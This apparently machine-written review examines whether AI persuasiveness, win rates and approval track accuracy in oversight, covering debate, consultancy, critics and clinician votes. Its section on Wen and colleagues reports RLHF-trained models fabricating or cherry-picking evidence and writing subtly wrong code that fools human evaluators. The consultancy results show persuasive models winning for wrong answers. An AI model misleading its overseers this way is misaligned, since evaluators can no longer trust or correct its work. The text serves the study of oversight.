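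The result assumes that the overseer scores answers the same way in both tasks and that the two answers in a pair are independent random draws. Many tests instead pair two answers to the same problem, which can make an overseer look better. Suppose the right and wrong answers to an easy problem score 9 and 8, and those to a hard problem score 3 and 2. The right answer wins both same-problem pairs, so the overseer's accuracy is 100%. But there are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer wins only three, because the right answer to the hard problem loses to the wrong answer to the easy one. With a threshold of 5, this overseer would approve both answers to the easy problem and reject both answers to the hard one, so half of its verdicts would be right.

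AI models may also fail to use the same scores when comparing two answers as when scoring each one separately. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tested how well models judge mathematical proofs, using both methods. RISE-Judge had an accuracy of 18.9% with separate scores and 32.0% with direct comparisons, while Gödel-Prover-SFT had 36.4% with separate scores and 0.8% with direct comparisons. Gödel-Prover-SFT's choices depended heavily on which proof came first, and the test counted a comparison as correct only if the model chose the right proof in both orders.

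### How many wrong answers get approved

Even when all the assumptions hold, pairwise accuracy doesn't determine how often an overseer approves a wrong answer. Comparing two answers requires no threshold, but approving one does. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, and pairwise accuracy is 90%. The averages are then about 1.81 standard deviations apart, and the same overseer could produce any of these results:

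| Threshold | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 30% | 1% |
| Strict | 57% | 5% |
| Midway | 82% | 18% |
| Lenient | 95% | 43% |

An overseer with 90% pairwise accuracy might therefore approve 1% of wrong answers or more than 40% of them. The best threshold depends on how harmful it would be to approve a wrong answer or to reject good work, and neither harm affects pairwise accuracy.

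Real results can leave a range just as wide. *Euston* (2026) describes a model for spotting false mathematics and tests it on 200 pairs of statements, each made up of an original and a corrupted version. The model gave the two statements different verdicts in 41% of pairs, and in 84.1% of those it correctly identified the corrupted one. Counting the other pairs as half right gives an accuracy of 64.0%. If every verdict is either "sound" or "corrupted", the model approved the corrupted statement and rejected the original in about 6.5% of pairs. In the remaining 59%, it either approved both statements or rejected both. These figures are therefore consistent with the model approving anywhere from 6.5% to 65.5% of the corrupted statements.

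Some AI judges do approve almost everything. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), the language model Qwen3-8B gave most answers the maximum rating of 10, largely regardless of correctness. After training, it used more of the scale and its ratings tracked correctness much better. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises treating reward models' scores mainly as rankings unless someone has checked what the scores mean in absolute terms. To find out how often an overseer wrongly approves an answer, researchers have to show it answers one at a time, have it apply the threshold it would use in practice, and count how many wrong answers it approves.

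## Experiments that measured both preference and accuracy

Finding out whether preference and accuracy diverge takes experiments that measure both, because arithmetic can show only that they might. In a 2024 study, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive models made the judge more accurate when two AI models debated each other, but less accurate when one model argued alone.

### Debate and consultancy

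The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test, and each had one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so the answer key was unusually reliable.

In a debate, two AI models that could read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. In the alternative, called consultancy, one model argued for a single answer and responded to questions about it. The consultant defended the wrong answer half the time, and the judge did not know when.

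| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between that judge and one given neither the story nor a debate.

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive without using the correct answers. In their main method, a model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and another model standing in for the judge picked the most convincing one. They entered 20 debaters in a tournament and turned the win rates into Elo scores. To measure accuracy, they had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a different set of questions. Judges reached clearly more accurate verdicts when the debaters had higher Elo scores. This also held for AI judges that had not helped choose the arguments.

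The same selection also made consultants more persuasive, but judges became less accurate. Both trends come from experiments with AI judges. The experiments with human judges in the table used only one strong model, so they show that debate helped people, but not whether people judge better when debaters have higher win rates.

### Why the trends went in opposite directions

The earlier arithmetic for debaters also applies to consultants. If a consultant persuades the judge 90% of the time when it argues for the right answer and 50% of the time when it argues for the wrong one, its win rate and the judge's accuracy are both 70%. If selection raises those rates to 92% and 70%, the win rate rises to 81% but the judge's accuracy falls to 61%. If the consultant always won, the judge's accuracy would be 50%.

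Khan and colleagues found that selection helped consultants more when they argued for incorrect answers. They suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers but poor at defending incorrect ones, which would leave more room for improvement when defending incorrect answers. The study did not test this explanation.

Debaters can become more persuasive for both correct and incorrect answers, so the judge's accuracy depends on which improves more. Khan and colleagues gave each debater two Elo scores, one for defending the correct answer and one for defending the incorrect one. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the gap between these scores determines the judge's predicted accuracy, which is 50% with no gap and 76% if the score for correct answers is 200 points higher. If selection raised both scores by 100 points, the debater would beat other models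 more often, but the judge would be no more accurate. In the experiment, debaters scored higher when defending correct answers, and the gap was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall.

The truth probably had this advantage partly because the quotes were genuine. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotes, judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy. Judges were much more accurate with the quotes alone than with both quotes and arguments. Khan and colleagues also note that, without verified evidence, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story.

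An opponent helps because it can supply quotes that the other side leaves out. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of every case that a human judge got wrong. In debates, judges most commonly erred because the debater defending the correct answer argued weakly, often because of poorly chosen quotes. In consultancies, they most commonly erred because they failed to get key quotes from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

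Taking the majority of several AI verdicts on the same debate raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, but it slightly lowered accuracy in consultancy, where the judge's mistakes may have been more consistent.

### Later debate studies

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these results extend beyond reading comprehension. The researchers used nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with AI models as both debaters and judges. They measured accuracy against the datasets' own answers.

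Judge accuracy was only slightly higher when debaters had higher Elo scores. The link was clearest on tasks where the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debaters differed less in persuasiveness and judge accuracy varied less. Judges may depend less on debaters when they can work on the question themselves.

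All the debaters did better when defending correct answers, but this advantage did not clearly grow with their overall Elo scores. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments raised one model's Elo score without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues usually chose from more arguments and used a stand-in for the judge to pick the best one, whereas Kenton and colleagues had the debater's own model pick. These differences may explain some of the difference in results.

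Kenton and colleagues also let a consultant defend whichever answer it chose. On questions where the judge had the same text as the consultant, the consultant chose the right answer 84% of the time. The judge was about equally likely to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. A judge who always accepted this consultant's answer would be 84% accurate and give the consultant a 100% win rate, but would never catch a mistake.

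When the model instead had to debate an opponent, the judge agreed with its chosen answer less often, rejecting more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones. With the strongest judge, these effects roughly cancelled out on several tasks, so overall accuracy was about the same as in consultancy. Debate might still be more useful for an overseer meant to catch an AI's mistakes, since the overseer would catch more of them.

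Two measures of preference can also disagree. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four AI models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They first asked each model for its view several times and in different wordings, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. Models won more debates when they defended the side they had favored. But when GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same model, it tended to prefer the one that went against that model's view, particularly for its clarity and relevance.

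Different AI models judged the debates and the individual arguments, so the disagreement may reflect differences between the judges as well as between the questions they answered. The dilemmas had no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show which measure is the better guide to accuracy.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from 2026, measures accuracy but not preference. It is still useful because its debates resemble assisted code review. One model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model writes a critique that agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Test suites and known solutions show whether the judge is right.

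Adding the critic improved verdicts in three of five combinations of models, compared with letting the first model defend its solution alone. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. In the three combinations that improved, the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

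The critic helped in the three combinations where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less of the work once it had a critique to read. For one judge, the share of correct verdicts that included such a check fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. With only five combinations, it is hard to separate these two conditions from each other or from the models' general ability.

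A rater comparing critiques would not see whether the overseer checks them. The same critique could have the same win rate in both groups of models but improve verdicts in only one.

### When approval rises and accuracy falls

Preference can also mislead when developers use it to train the AI that people are overseeing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to earn higher rewards and compared human verdicts on their answers before and after this training. One model answered QuALITY questions and gave an argument for each answer, while the other wrote programs.

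For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they didn't have enough human evaluations to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

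The evaluators then judged 250 answers from each version of a model without knowing which version had written them. On the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. On the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes and could run the code. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. Verdicts were checked against QuALITY's answers for reading and full test suites for programming, which averaged 34 tests per program.

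| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

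The figures also indicate which answers gained approval. If correctness had not changed, the 14.3-point rise in approval of programs would be the sum of the extra approvals of right and wrong programs, and the 14.4-point rise in errors would be the extra approvals of wrong programs minus those of right ones. The two figures are almost the same, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. For the first reading experiment, the same calculation implies about 11 more approvals of wrong answers per 100 and about 5 fewer approvals of right ones, so the 6-point rise in approval understates how much the verdicts changed.

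Wen and colleagues found several reasons for the extra mistakes. Training had favored work that looked correct in a quick check. After training, the reading model more often invented evidence or selected only the evidence that supported its answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite containing errors.

This experiment measured approval of single answers, not pairwise wins. Someone comparing the old and new answers side by side might have noticed a contradiction between them or been even more impressed by the new one. Evaluators might also have made fewer mistakes with looser time limits, since a typical passage had about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), more than most people can read in three minutes. Still, the result shows that approval can rise substantially because overseers make more errors.

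### Clinicians' votes and safety ratings

Experts should be harder to mislead within their own field. *Preferred, Not Safer*, published in August 2026, tests this with 26,804 votes by more than 700 clinicians on answers from 13 AI models. The clinicians chose the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. These ratings were the measure of safety, so the study compares two kinds of expert opinion and includes no data on patient outcomes.

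The study concludes that preference is a poor guide to safety. But its analysis of individual votes, which covers about 5,200 comparisons with complete ratings, gives a more favorable picture:

| Rating of the preferred answer | Accuracy | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the other answer's | 61.0% | 54.0% |
| The same | 36.9% | 42.0% |
| Lower | 2.1% | 4.0% |

When two answers had different accuracy ratings, clinicians preferred the more accurate one about 97% of the time. When the harmlessness ratings differed, they preferred the less harmful answer 93% of the time. The study emphasizes that 39 to 46% of votes "carry no positive safety signal", depending on the criterion, but most of those votes were between answers with equal ratings. A clinician who put safety first and used clarity to break ties would produce the same pattern.

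These percentages probably overstate the agreement, because the same clinician voted and gave the ratings. Someone who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything. Ratings from a second clinician who had not seen the vote would be a better test.

The study also compares two groups of features as predictors of votes. Accuracy and harmlessness ratings score 0.55 on a measure of fit where higher is better, while length, clarity and completeness score 0.59. All the features together score only 0.73, so the two groups contain much of the same information. The small difference between them is therefore weak evidence that clinicians chose style over safety, particularly since completeness can affect a patient's safety.

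The comparison between whole models is less reassuring but harder to interpret. The study reports a correlation of −0.61 between models' preference rankings and how often clinicians rated their answers harmful. However, the preference scores and failure rates in its main table of 12 models give a correlation of only −0.06. The study also contrasts the most preferred model, which had a failure rate of 18.0%, with a "more conservative" model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a rate of 7.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was the second most preferred of the 12.

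Even an accurate correlation would be hard to interpret, because the models answered different questions. Some received many electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and clinicians judged about 90% of the answers about these inaccurate or harmful. A model that received more of them would have a higher failure rate even if it beat its opponent on every one. The study lists this limitation. Its individual votes are better evidence about whether voters prefer safer answers, because each vote compares two answers about the same case.

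### When expert preference is the standard

On some oversight tasks, no one can yet check the answer, so researchers use expert preference as a substitute for the truth. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) scored AI models on how often they picked the AI safety research proposal that an experienced researcher preferred. The AI model is the overseer here, and its score is a form of pairwise accuracy.

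Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had rated them at least two points apart. Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with the choice an estimated 77% of the time.

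The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The others scored as low as about 41%, but none was clearly better or worse than the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, guessing will usually score between about 40% and 60%, so 41% doesn't mean a model consistently prefers worse proposals.

Fable 5 agreed with the expert labels on 60% of pairs. The 60% for CriticGPT's assisted reviewers is instead a win rate, which measures how often raters preferred their work. Fable 5 disagreed with the experts on 40% of pairs even though Baig and colleagues had chosen pairs with a clear favorite.

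Some of those disagreements had little to do with research quality. Changing the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs that shared a question rose by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs.

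Before discussion, and regardless of their confidence, researchers agreed only 53% of the time on proposals written for the same question. Selecting confident judgments and large rating differences made the labels more consistent, but it also removed the close calls that a working overseer would face, so the 77% doesn't describe how often researchers agree about ordinary proposals.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The paper's schedule fits that estimate, with 90 minutes for reading and 60 for discussing each set of 15 proposals. Researchers with more time might have reached different conclusions. Even strong agreement among researchers' ratings can't show which proposal would have led to more useful research.

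### When preference and accuracy move together

The table includes only experiments with some measure of both preference and accuracy. The CriticGPT study measured preference and tested against ground truth in separate experiments with different versions of the critic, so its row is a looser comparison than the others.

| Experiment | Preference | Accuracy | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debate | Debaters' win rates rose | Judges became more accurate | Together |
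| Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Consultants' win rates rose | Judges became less accurate | Opposite |
| Kenton and colleagues, different debaters | Elo scores rose | Judges became slightly more accurate, mainly when they couldn't see the source | Weakly together |
| Kenton and colleagues, best of four arguments | Elo score rose | No significant change | No clear link |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Approval rose by 14.3 points | Evaluators' accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.3% | Opposite |
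| *Preferred, Not Safer*, individual votes | Clinicians chose one answer | They usually rated it at least as accurate | Mostly together |
| *Preferred, Not Safer*, whole models | Some models won more votes | Harmful answers were about as common | No clear link, but the cases differed |
| CriticGPT | Assisted reviewers had a 60.4% win rate | No significant gain in a separate test | No clear link |

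These cases seem to differ in whether the change that made work more appealing helped right answers more than wrong ones. Khan and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they used the same stories and the same methods for making models persuasive in debate and consultancy. Persuasion helped the right side more in debate, where the model had an opponent, and the wrong side more in consultancy, where it had none.

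Access to the evidence doesn't by itself give right answers this advantage. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could look at the passage, whereas Khan and colleagues' human judges had never read the story and were still right 88% of the time after seeing a debate. The experiments used different models and questions, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable. Still, an opposing debater who finds the relevant quote may help an overseer more than a full text the overseer has no time to read.

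Having an opponent does not guarantee a gain either. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, choosing more persuasive arguments did not significantly improve verdicts. In the 2026 proposer-critic study, a critic helped only when it had information the judge lacked and the judge checked what the critic had written. The clinicians may have needed less help because they could recognize many errors themselves.

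This explanation fits the results, but most of the experiments were not designed to test it. Removing the quotes from Khan and colleagues' debates would test it. If right answers gain more from persuasion because debaters can prove their quotes are genuine, selecting for higher win rates should improve accuracy less without the quotes, and might even reduce it, as it did in consultancy.
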